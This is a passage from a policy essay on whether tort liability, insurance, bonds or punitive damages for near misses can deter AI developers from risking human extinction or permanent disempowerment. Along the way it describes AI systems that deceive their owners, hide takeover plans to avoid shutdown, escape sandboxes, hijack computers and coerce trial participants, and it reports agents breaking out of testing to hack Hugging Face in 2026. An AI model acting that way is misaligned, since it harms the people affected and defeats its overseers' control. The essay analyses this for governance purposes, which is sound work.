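Suppose AI systems took control permanently but gave everyone a generous income. In Goodin's terms, this would be ends-displacing compensation, because people would get comfort in place of power. Means-replacing compensation would have to give them another way to direct their own future. Money can do that as long as it can buy influence over those in charge, through campaigns, newspapers and lawyers, but permanent disempowerment by definition rules out such influence.

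Temporary losses are different because the thing itself can be returned. Goodin calls this restitution and distinguishes it from compensation. A country that regains its independence after an occupation gets self-government back, and money can then help with the damage done in the meantime.

The closest existing parallel may be the small island states that could disappear under rising seas. *The Irreplaceability of Place* applies Goodin's distinction to people who lose a homeland and finds both kinds of compensation inadequate, impossible or inappropriate. It adds that offering substitute satisfactions can make the harm worse. An income from whoever had taken power might also worsen the harm if it made people more dependent on them.

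Some people would probably accept money in exchange for self-government. Plenty of citizens never vote, and a comfortable life might leave them feeling no worse off. But self-government belongs to people jointly, so those willing to give it up cannot do so on everyone else's behalf.

### Paying people beforehand for the risk

The best reply to this argument is that people could be compensated for the risk in advance, while they can still use the money. Employers already do this when they pay higher wages for dangerous jobs, and a worker who is never injured keeps the extra pay.

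Nozick says a society can prohibit a risky activity, allow it if the people harmed are paid, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk is paid. If death cannot be compensated, he thinks the third option might be the next best. He also suggests that people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths by selling the right to it, while alive, to a company that buys many such rights. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 million award, the right would be worth at most $100. This would not work for extinction, because the buyer could never collect, so people would have to be paid directly.

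The cost of compensating people for a risk of extinction looks manageable when the risk is very small. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person would be owed $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or $80 billion in total for eight billion people. At a 1% chance, each person would be owed $100,000, and the total would be $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Even that is probably too low, because people want more money per unit of risk as the risk grows.

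Consent is a bigger difficulty than cost. According to *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* (1987), the bargain over wages works when workers take the risk knowingly and voluntarily. A miner can look for another job, but nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction. Getting everyone to agree would be impossible if even a few people refused any sum, as some did in the airport survey. A government could accept the risk on its citizens' behalf, as governments do with many smaller risks, but most of the people exposed would live in other countries.

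Nozick allows some harms without prior consent when negotiating with the victims would be impossible or very costly. But he excludes acts that people would fear even if they expected full compensation. If a stranger told you he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 for it, you would spend the month worrying, even if $2,000 fully covered the injury. A tiny risk may cause no fear on its own, but Nozick notes that many tiny risks together can. Several AI developers could each impose a risk too small to worry about and together create one that frightens people.

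He also objects that a payment leaving people exactly as well off as before gives the whole benefit of the deal to the person taking the risk. In a real negotiation, people would hold out for a share of that benefit, so each should receive at least $10.

The exposure is also unequal, although extinction would kill everyone. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom. That is plausible for driving, but with advanced AI, a few companies impose the risk and most people impose nothing comparable on them. Poorer people tend to accept less money for the same danger, so paying everyone the least they would take would give poorer people less for losing their lives. Nozick points out that children do badly even under Fried's arrangement, because those who die young never get the benefit of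 imposing risks on others.

Future people cannot agree to the risk or receive money for it now. A government could hold their compensation in a trust, but if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to receive it. The trust could pay future people only if the catastrophe did not happen.

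## What deterrent remains if payment falls due only after the catastrophe?

Liability for an irremediable catastrophe might deter developers even though it could not compensate anyone, just as Shavell's fine for a child's death would deter even though it is not paid to the family. Whether liability deters developers depends on how much they expect to lose.

### Injurers who cannot pay in full

An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects the injurer's behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cause $100,000 in damages just like one that would cause $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way.

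To put this in general terms, let x be the amount an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, H the harm an accident would cause and W the injurer's assets. Spending more makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of care for society keeps the combined cost of precautions and accidents as low as possible, so it minimises

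x + p(x)H.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays H after an accident if it can afford to. Otherwise it pays everything it has, which is W. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)min(H, W),

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. An injurer that could pay in full chooses the best level of care. One that couldn't spends too little, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that the problem gets worse as the injurer gets poorer. If its assets are low enough, it may take no care at all.

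A judgment-proof injurer may also go ahead with an activity it ought to abandon. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may find the plant profitable only because it ignores the losses it could never pay for.

### Paying too little and never being made to pay

A judgment-proof company at least hands over what it has. After an irremediable catastrophe, nobody collects anything. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, separate these two problems, which earlier economists had treated as one. Their "disappearing defendant" may have plenty of money but escapes liability some of the time. If a is the probability that a court holds the injurer liable, it minimises

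x + a·p(x)min(H, W).

Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of harm. A company with only $250 million in assets would pay $250 million each time the accident happened. A company with $1 billion that courts hold liable one time in four would also pay $250 million per accident on average. If care affects only the probability of an accident, the two companies have the same incentive to take care.

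When a precaution reduces the size of the harm, as lifeboats do, a company that sometimes escapes liability still has a reason to take it, because fewer deaths mean lower damages whenever a court holds the company liable. A company that would go bankrupt with or without lifeboats has no such reason. Weil makes a similar point in Noema about an AI developer that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed everything the company has, further deaths cost it nothing more. An emergency shutdown system that could limit a disaster to one million deaths instead of ten million would not save the company any money.

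After an irremediable catastrophe, *a* is zero. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan consider only values above zero, but they show that injurers take less care as *a* falls. At zero the second term disappears, so the injurer minimises *x* by spending nothing on care, however wealthy it is.

The usual remedies fail if no court can collect damages after the catastrophe. Shavell suggests requiring judgment-proof injurers to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance, or making related parties such as parent companies liable too. Each of these would only give a court more money to collect. For defendants who sometimes escape liability, the standard remedy is to increase the damages. If courts catch an injurer one time in four, they can charge it four times the harm. But if the chance of paying is zero, no multiple is large enough. Weil's punitive damages would avoid this problem by falling due after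 smaller accidents.

### An $80 quadrillion harm

Much of the incentive to take care is lost because the damages would be too large to pay. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. Extinction Bounties, a website about setting fines for risking human extinction, does the same multiplication and calls the result a lower bound. The estimate leaves out future generations, which makes it too low, but it also applies an American figure to poorer countries, which may make it too high.

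Suppose a developer is about to train a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction if it takes no precautions. Spending on care reduces the chance according to

p(x) = 0.001 · exp(−x/k), where k = $100 million.

Each $230 million spent on care cuts the remaining risk by 90%. Both the starting risk and the effect of spending are invented.

The developer should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the expected harm by only a dollar. With this formula, that happens when the remaining expected harm equals k, and the best level of care is

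x = k · ln(0.001H/k) = $100 million × ln(800,000),

or about $1.36 billion. The chance of extinction is then about 1 in 800 million.

Suppose the developer has $1 trillion in assets and expects to lose them all in court if the catastrophe happens. Replacing H with W in the formula gives spending of $100 million × ln(10), or about $230 million. The developer would spend nothing if it expected to keep all its assets.

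| What the developer expects to lose | Spending on care | Remaining chance of extinction | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 quadrillion | $1.36 billion | 1 in 800 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $230 million | 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion |
| Nothing | Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion |

A developer with $1 trillion to lose would spend about a sixth of the right amount on care, leaving the risk 80,000 times too high. A developer with less than $100 billion to lose would spend nothing, because even the first dollar of care would save it less than a dollar.

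The exact value of H matters little. If extinction were a tenth as bad, the right amount to spend would fall from $1.36 billion to $1.13 billion, still about five times what the developer with $1 trillion would choose.

The example also assumes that the developer doesn't pay for care out of W. If it did, every dollar it spent on care would leave a dollar less for a court to take. This can matter a great deal when accidents are likely, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that it can lead some injurers to take too much care. Here the probability is so low that dropping the assumption would change the developer's spending by only about $13,000.

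A negligence rule wouldn't solve the problem, even if courts could collect the $1 trillion. Shavell shows that the chance to avoid liability can persuade some injurers to take proper care even though they could not pay for all the harm. But in this example proper care costs $1.36 billion, while falling short of the standard costs the developer only $330 million ($230 million of care and $100 million of expected damages). Meeting the standard would become the cheaper choice only if the developer had roughly $29 quadrillion to lose.

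The same $330 million determines whether the developer trains the system at all. The developer will go ahead if it expects to earn more than that, even though the training would cause $8 trillion of expected harm.

### The developer's own survival

Developers who face no liability may still take some care because they do not want to die. As Weil told AXRP, a developer that destroys the world also kills itself, but its own loss is far smaller than the world's.

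Suppose the owners value everything they would lose, including the company and their own lives, at $1 trillion. They will spend $230 million on care, the same as the developer that expected to lose $1 trillion in court. They will do so with or without a liability law, because extinction would take everything they have anyway. Even a court that survived the catastrophe and could seize all their property would not make them spend more. Deterrence therefore requires a payer, an enforcer, and an injurer who would still have something to lose after the catastrophe.

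Concern for other people could reduce the risk more than self-preservation does. If the owners also valued every other person's life at $10,000, a thousandth of the regulators' figure, they would have about $81 trillion at stake and would spend about $670 million on precautions. The risk would then be about an eightieth of what it would be if they acted only to protect themselves. Many people who build AI probably do care about strangers at least this much, but a liability law can't make the others care.

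Self-preservation is a weaker motive when the catastrophe is permanent disempowerment, because the owners might survive with their wealth intact, and some might even expect to end up in charge. Owners who kept their wealth would still have something a court could take, and the threat of losing it would have made them more careful. The missing penalty therefore weakens deterrence against disempowerment, whereas it would have added nothing in the case of extinction.

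Weil gives an example of how little protection self-preservation offers. A developer has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If the world's destruction is valued as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the expected loss is $80 billion, which exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion, so the gamble is bad for the world. But owners with $1 trillion at stake have an expected loss of only $1 million. They would accept the gamble even if the chance of destroying the world were almost 5%.

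Weil's conclusion about the gamble depends partly on which other benefits and harms are counted. If customers gained another $40 billion in expectation, going ahead would be worthwhile on these numbers. Counting future generations, as Weil does, would weigh against it. But neither change would affect what the owners want to do, because they give the risk little weight.

Self-preservation also deters only developers who believe in the danger. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this objection, and Weil accepted that liability alone would have less effect on someone like Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who did not really believe in extinction risk from AI. In the worked example, owners with $1 trillion at stake who thought the starting risk was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would spend nothing. A developer that made the same mistake but expected to bear the full $80 quadrillion would still spend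 $1.13 billion. The less a developer has at stake, the more easily underestimating the risk can remove its reason to be careful.

Companies may often underestimate the danger. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups, and he also mentions the winner's curse. When several companies estimate the same danger, some will guess too low, and those are most likely to go ahead.

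Competition can weaken the motive further, even among people who estimate the risk correctly. Suppose the chance of extinction in Weil's gamble were 10%. Owners with $1 trillion at stake would expect to lose $100 billion and gain only $50 billion, so they would refuse. Now suppose they are 90% sure that a rival would take the same gamble if they didn't. Refusing would lower the chance of extinction only from 10% to 9%, so they would go ahead, because refusing would reduce their expected loss by $10 billion but forfeit $50 billion in expected profit.

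If a court could collect damages, a rival's behavior would matter much less, because a company would owe money for the catastrophe it caused even if another company would otherwise have caused one. Self-preservation gives owners no extra reason to avoid causing the catastrophe themselves, because they die whichever company is responsible. This seriously weakens self-preservation as a deterrent in an industry that Trout describes as being in an "existential race" for market share.

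### Why insurers would not charge for extinction

Weil hopes that compulsory insurance would help restrain developers who don't believe in the danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that it would bring in "a more cautious decision maker", since developers could go ahead only if they persuaded an insurer to sell them an affordable policy.

Compulsory insurance could work well for ordinary accidents. Before administrative costs and profit, the premium equals the probability that the insurer has to pay multiplied by the amount it would pay. Shavell describes someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can observe what they do, they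 also have more reason to be careful, because reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 without insurance.

An insurer would pay no claims after human extinction, so its premiums would not cover that risk. Suppose a developer buys a $100 billion policy, and the insurer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a survivable disaster that would use up the whole amount. The insurer would charge $100 million a year for that risk. If there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, it would charge nothing more. A developer that halved only the risk of extinction would therefore get no discount.

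Even a cautious insurer that fully understands the danger has no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction. If it added another $100 million to the premium for that risk, a competitor could win the customer by leaving the charge out, and would never have to pay a claim for extinction. Insurers also have no financial reason to charge for losses above the policy's limit in a survivable disaster. At $10 million per death, 10,000 deaths would exhaust the $100 billion policy, so the insurer would pay no more for a million deaths than for 10,000.

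An insurer's managers also want to stay alive, so they might refuse to cover a project that frightened them. But they would be acting on the same motive as the developer's owners, and turning away a profitable customer.

Developers would have little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily. Shavell points out that if someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would not bear without insurance. If an insurer did charge for the risk of extinction, the whole charge would pay for damages that nobody could collect.

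Compulsory insurance could even make developers less careful. In Shavell's model, if insurers cannot observe care, a fully insured injurer takes none, because its premium stays the same and the insurer pays for any accident. In his example, a utility with $200 million of its own might pay for more frequent inspections or better training at its nuclear plant to protect that money, but would lose this incentive if it had to buy $1 billion of cover. Outsiders may find it at least as hard to judge how carefully a company trains an AI system. If insurance led developers to drop precautions against survivable accidents, and those precautions also reduced the risk of extinction, that risk would go up.

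Trout favours a more promising design, in which a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the few large developers it covers, would insure the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. With no competitors to undercut it, the insurer could enforce safety standards and pay for research. Some of this would probably make extinction less likely too, but the insurer would save money only by preventing disasters it might have to pay for. How much this protects against extinction depends on whether the precautions that prevent those disasters also prevent extinction, which is also the main question about heavy damages for near misses.

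### Deposits that developers get back

A refundable bond seems to avoid all these difficulties. The developer deposits money with the government before training a dangerous system, and the government returns it unless there is a catastrophe. Because the government already has the money, it can keep it without going to court, even if the developer is insolvent.

Requiring developers to deposit the money in advance would work for large disasters that people survive. A developer that had deposited $1 trillion could not avoid paying for a million deaths by going bankrupt. Its owners would still be alive and would have wanted the money back, so they would have had a reason to prevent the disaster.

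A bond that a company's owners forfeit if humanity goes extinct gives them no new reason to take care, because the money would be worthless to them after extinction anyway. Suppose they have $100 billion in a company account. If the world ends, they lose the use of it whether or not they have moved it into a bond. If the world survives, they have it either way.

The bond costs the company money even if no catastrophe happens. To use invented rates, if the government paid 4% interest on a $100 billion deposit and the company could have earned 10% elsewhere, the company would lose $6 billion a year. It might abandon a project to avoid that loss. But if it went ahead, it would lose the same amount however careful it was, unless the government reduced the deposit for safer projects. The company would then have a reason to be safer, because it would have less money tied up, but the threat of losing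 the deposit would still add no incentive.

The one small exception is that a bond stops the owners from spending the money before the catastrophe. If they would otherwise have spent it this year, they can now enjoy it only if the world still exists when the government returns the deposit, which gives them slightly more reason to prevent the catastrophe. The effect is probably tiny for very rich owners, who already have more than they can easily spend. They might also be able to borrow against the refund and spend that money now.

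A large bond would also keep out developers that could not raise the money. This might reduce the risk, because developers with less to lose take less care. Shavell studies a similar rule that requires injurers to hold a minimum amount of assets. He finds that the rule can usefully exclude poor and careless injurers but does not make the remaining ones more careful. It also excludes some whose activities would have been worth the risk.

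After permanent disempowerment, the owners might still value their deposit, so the threat of losing it could in principle deter them. But whoever had taken control would decide what happened to the money, and could return it.

### A bet on the end of the world

People who bet on the end of the world face the same problem. If an optimist promises to pay a pessimist when the world ends, the pessimist can never collect. Caplan (2017) describes a bet that avoids this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan, an economist who thinks the fear that AI could kill everyone is fanciful, paid $100 up front to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of it. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that isn't aligned with human values has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth then.

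Yudkowsky benefits even if he is right, because he can spend the $100 before the world ends. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same principle, in which Caplan paid $250 for a promise of $500 in 2030, again adjusted for inflation.

Like a developer who has posted a refundable bond, Caplan has handed over money that he will get back only if the world survives. He will get back twice as much, but the extra money rewards him for waiting and does not make losing his stake after extinction any more painful. He wrote that he saw the first bet mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. The second bet doubles his money in less than four years, a return of about 19% a year or more. People considering such bets also compare them with ordinary loans. In the discussion of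 *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a similar bet for 10,000 euros, one participant mentions borrowing at about 10%.

The bets are weak evidence of how likely the end of the world is. Yudkowsky commented that his bet did not necessarily reflect a strong opinion. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one, and Yudkowsky joked that he hoped to use Caplan's record to save the world.

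Caplan added that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending for any reason, since he could not collect his winnings whatever the cause. A developer likewise could not recover its deposit, whatever ended the world. In the comments on the first bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. His bank would lose the money, but banks do not try to prevent the end of the world to protect their mortgages. A refundable bond would give AI developers the same financial interest in human survival that every lender already has.

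## Can heavy damages for smaller accidents replace the missing penalty?

A court cannot collect damages from a developer after extinction, but it may be able to collect them after a smaller, similar accident that happens first. If those damages were large enough, developers would pay for the risk of extinction while there were still courts to make them. The claim that only charges paid in advance can deter would then be false, because developers would pay these damages after an accident.

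Weil and the economist Robin Hanson have each worked out how to set such damages.

### Hanson's checklist

Hanson's *Foom Liability* is about a scenario AI writers call "foom", in which an AI system that is supposed to improve itself makes a sudden, secret and enormous advance. Its goals change, its owners don't notice in time, and it kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are. Because so many separate things have to go wrong, he expects many near misses for every full catastrophe. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners without being capable enough to do lasting damage. Developers who had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, would try to prevent them, which would also make the worst case less likely.

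Hanson would apply strict liability and set the damages at

D = (M + H) · F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose (M above zero, F above one). N counts how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
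- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property that was not its owner's

Hanson leaves M and F open, so suppose for illustration that M is $1 million and F is 3. An AI agent that runs a company's marketing hijacks other people's computers to get more done, hides this from its owner and causes $2 million of damage. It meets four of the eight conditions because it is an agent, has a wide range of tasks, deceived people and stole. The owner owes ($1 million + $2 million) × 3^4, or $243 million. For the same damage, the owner would owe $3 million if none of the conditions were met and about $19.7 billion if all eight were. M matters when a close miss does hardly any damage. The owner would still owe about $6.6 billion for an accident that met all eight conditions but caused only $10,000 of damage.

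Hanson would require developers to carry insurance for these sums. He later added that much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims, which would also give people less reason to seek injury for the payout. Yudkowsky commented that he could see the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

A court could apply the checklist without estimating the probability of human extinction, so people who disagree about that probability could still agree on the rule. Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would, because a system can be "sorta kinda self-improving" and someone has to decide whether that counts. He also finds it arbitrary to weight every condition equally.

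Another weakness of the checklist is that it fits only one kind of catastrophe. Suppose terrorists use a chatbot to design a pathogen and kill three people before the police stop them. The chatbot meets the condition of being able to do a wide range of tasks, but it may meet no others, so the damages would only triple, even though the attack might have killed millions.

### Weil's formula

Weil tries to charge for the risk itself. He wants the punitive damages from all the smaller accidents to add up to the expected harm from catastrophes that are too large for the developer to pay for. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, each plaintiff's share is

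S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is now the expected harm from those catastrophes in money, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensatory damages for everyone the system harms.

EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If those precautions reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the injuries the developer can pay for.

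On AXRP, Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. If these losses are valued at $10 trillion and $80 quadrillion, as before, their expected costs are $1 billion and $80 billion. N is therefore $81 billion, nearly all of it from extinction, which is a hundred times less likely than the smaller disaster.

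Weil's usual example of a near miss is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is then $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. With the AXRP figures, each would receive $810 million.

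Suppose the same system also misread some patients' test results, causing another $10 million of harm. The elasticity is 0.8 for preventing deception and 0.2 for preventing misread tests (both invented), so the average is 0.5. The deceived participants now share $64.8 billion and the other patients $16.2 billion. The deceived participants get more because preventing deception would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

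The developer owes $81 billion in total either way. It would owe the same amount if the elasticities were 0.08 and 0.02, even though preventing either injury would then do very little to prevent the catastrophe. The elasticities determine who receives the money, and the developer can reduce the total only by convincing the court that N is smaller. Weil also suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

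### Why a company that can't pay for extinction might still be careful

The developer in the earlier worked example has $1 trillion to lose and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. It would spend only $230 million on care, when the right amount is $1.36 billion.

Now suppose a near miss is certain to happen first, and a court then charges the developer for the expected harm that remains after its precautions. With no precautions, the expected harm is $80 trillion, and the developer loses everything it has, $1 trillion. If it spends $1.36 billion on care, the expected harm falls to $100 million, which it can easily pay even though it could never pay for extinction itself. Proper care then costs $1.46 billion in total, far less than $1 trillion, so the developer takes proper care.

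If the near miss has only a probability q of happening, the court has to divide the damages by q to keep the same average. A developer with a one in four chance of a near miss would owe four times as much when one occurred. Using the earlier symbols, the developer then minimises

x + min(p(x)H, qW),

and takes proper care as long as qW is more than $1.46 billion. With $1 trillion to lose, a 0.15% chance of a near miss is enough. With $20 billion, the chance has to be at least 7.3%. Below that, it is cheaper to spend nothing and risk bankruptcy.

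Weil's formula makes this correction if CT is the harm a court would have expected beforehand. But he also writes that estimating CT just means working out how much harm the system has actually done. If courts calculated CT that way, damages would not rise when near misses are unlikely, so a developer with a one in four chance of a near miss would expect to pay only a quarter of N.

The example shows that heavy damages for smaller accidents can work in principle. It assumes that near misses are reasonably likely, that developers cannot cheaply get rid of them, and that courts can tell a safer system from a more dangerous one.

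### Catastrophes without a warning

Some catastrophes may come without a warning shot, the term people who work on AI safety use for a smaller accident that happens first. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his proposal fails for these catastrophes, and that developers would then have too little reason to reduce the risk.

He doesn't think many are necessary. He told AXRP that the expectation of paying deters developers, so in principle the rule could work without a single award. The rule only requires that each dangerous system be likely to cause a smaller accident before it causes a catastrophe. Even if one system would cause a catastrophe without a smaller accident first, a slightly different system might cause the smaller accident first, so a developer that didn't know which it had built would still be careful.

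Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, while ten would probably be too few. If $20 billion is insurable, damages with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe could cover a $20 trillion loss, which is enough for a million deaths. Covering extinction would take four million warning shots per catastrophe. That ratio is more attainable than it sounds, because precautions make catastrophes rarer. In the worked example, proper care reduces the chance of extinction to 1 in 800 million, so even a 7.3% chance of a near miss is 58 million times greater.

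But the most dangerous systems may be the least likely to give a warning. A system capable enough to take over may also understand that a failed attempt would get it shut down, and wait until it can succeed. Daniel Filan raised this problem on AXRP, and Weil answered that some systems might still try to take over and fail, or have goals too narrow to make hiding worthwhile.

Less capable systems would probably make such mistakes first. But Weil expects developers to withdraw a system after it fails, and he would have courts assess any modified version separately. The developer would then pay for the risk from the withdrawn system but not for the risk from its successor, which might be much larger, unless the successor also caused a smaller accident. A gradual loss of human power might never involve an accident that could lead to heavy damages.

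### Removing the warnings and leaving the danger

Developers could also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A filter might stop an AI system from deceiving trial participants while leaving it just as likely to deceive its developer about something more important. Weil told AXRP that this worries him.

His formula does offer some protection. If the filter halves the chance of a near miss and leaves N unchanged, a court that uses expected harm for CT will double the punitive damages in each case, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay the same. Weil admits that the protection disappears if a developer eliminates every injury that anyone could sue over.

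In fact it disappears earlier, because no court can take more than the developer has. With N at $81 billion, a developer worth $1 trillion would owe everything it had once the chance of a near miss fell to 8.1%. Reducing the chance further would lower its expected payment even if the catastrophic risk stayed the same. A developer worth $100 billion would reach that point at 81%. So for all but the richest companies, suppressing near misses could lower the expected payment almost from the start.

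Companies may also avoid investigating or documenting risks because plaintiffs could use the records to prove negligence, as Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a central problem, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. He concludes that liability on its own is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

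Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is strict liability, under which an injured person would not need to prove what the company knew. That works for ordinary damages but not for Weil's punitive damages, because N depends on the information the developer had or should have had. A company whose tests revealed a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster could owe far more than one that never ran the tests, unless the jury decided that the second company should have run them. The other remedy is a legal duty to investigate and keep records. This would help with both kinds of damages, but it means Weil's proposal needs some regulation to work well.

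### Putting a number on something that didn't happen

Weil suggests that juries could use tests of the system to estimate N. Experts would list the ways it might have caused a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If those chances are 1% and 0.1%, and the catastrophe would kill a million people, that adds $100 million to N. The total is a lower bound, because the experts will not think of every way the system could cause a catastrophe.

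The jury is supposed to estimate the risk as it looked before the accident. Weil writes in his forum post that experts should not treat the accident as a reason to raise their estimates, since the developer could not have known it would happen. He was less strict on AXRP, where he said the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known. Jurors who have just heard from the victims may find this distinction hard to apply.

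He thinks jury mistakes are acceptable as long as juries are not biased and their awards roughly follow the risk. Juries already put a figure on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts. This answer fails when an award exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose the right award is $100 billion and the company has $200 billion. If one jury in ten awards $1 trillion and the rest award nothing, the average award is right. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so it expects to pay only $20 billion.

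Trout, who would rather charge developers a fee in advance, makes a broader complaint. He thinks courts' estimates will be improvised and highly variable, so developers will receive an "oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix and may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. A company facing $81 billion in damages probably would hire expensive lawyers. If $100 million of legal work cut its chance of losing by ten percentage points, it would save $8.1 billion on average. But if $230 million of safety work cut the risk by 90%, and the court recognised this, the company would save about $73 billion, so it would pay for both.

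Trout's complaint is much stronger if courts cannot recognise the improvement, because the safety work would then save nothing. Extinction is such a large loss that small differences in the estimated risk produce enormous differences in damages. An expert who put the chance at 1 in a billion would support damages of $80 million, and one who put it at 1 in 10,000 would support $8 trillion. Both estimates are well within the range of serious disagreement about AI, so a jury could easily choose between them by which expert seemed more likeable.

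Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury can at least see how the system failed. Regulators do need an estimate, but they can often act on a much rougher one than a jury needs. A rule that developers must test dangerous systems in isolation is worth having whether the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000, while the damages would differ by a factor of 100.

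### Would US courts allow it?

Heavy damages for smaller accidents probably cannot replace the missing penalty at present. US courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil describes as roughly gross negligence. A developer that took ordinary precautions would not owe them, and neither would most developers held strictly liable.

The size of the awards is another obstacle. Judges have used the Constitution's guarantee of due process to limit punitive damages that are many times the compensatory damages, although some precedents allow high multiples. The multiple is 200 in Weil's clinical trial example and would be 8,100 with his AXRP figures.

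Weil doesn't expect judges to change this. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement. Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning, but the US Supreme Court would ultimately decide whether it does.

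A legislature could also announce the damages before the first accident, whereas judges have to wait for a case. If AI advances quickly, the first suitable case might not finish before the catastrophe.

Some smaller changes would be easier to make. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let juries infer negligence when an AI system does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. A victim of the deceptive clinical trial could then reach a jury without showing exactly what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan thinks the victim might well win punitive damages if they could also prove that the developer knew the system was likely to behave that way. But those damages would punish what the developer did and would not have to match the risk of extinction.

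### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) mentions four other services that OpenAI's agents hacked and three unrelated cases that Anthropic found among its own systems. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot", according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

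So near misses happen, and at more than one company. The damage was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, called the known data loss "fairly benign". Ordinary damages for that loss would have little effect on a company of OpenAI's size.

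The main victim did not sue at first. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In late July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported. OpenAI had agreed to neither at that point. Three lawsuits from other parties followed:

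| Who sued OpenAI | What they claim | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, on 29 September | Breaches of California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws | A court order against unauthorised access, and safer development practices |
| Florida's attorney general | A reckless and unacceptably risky product | A ban on developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved |
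| California's attorney general, on 16 November | Public nuisance and unfair competition | A court order, and $2,500 from each of two defendants per violation |

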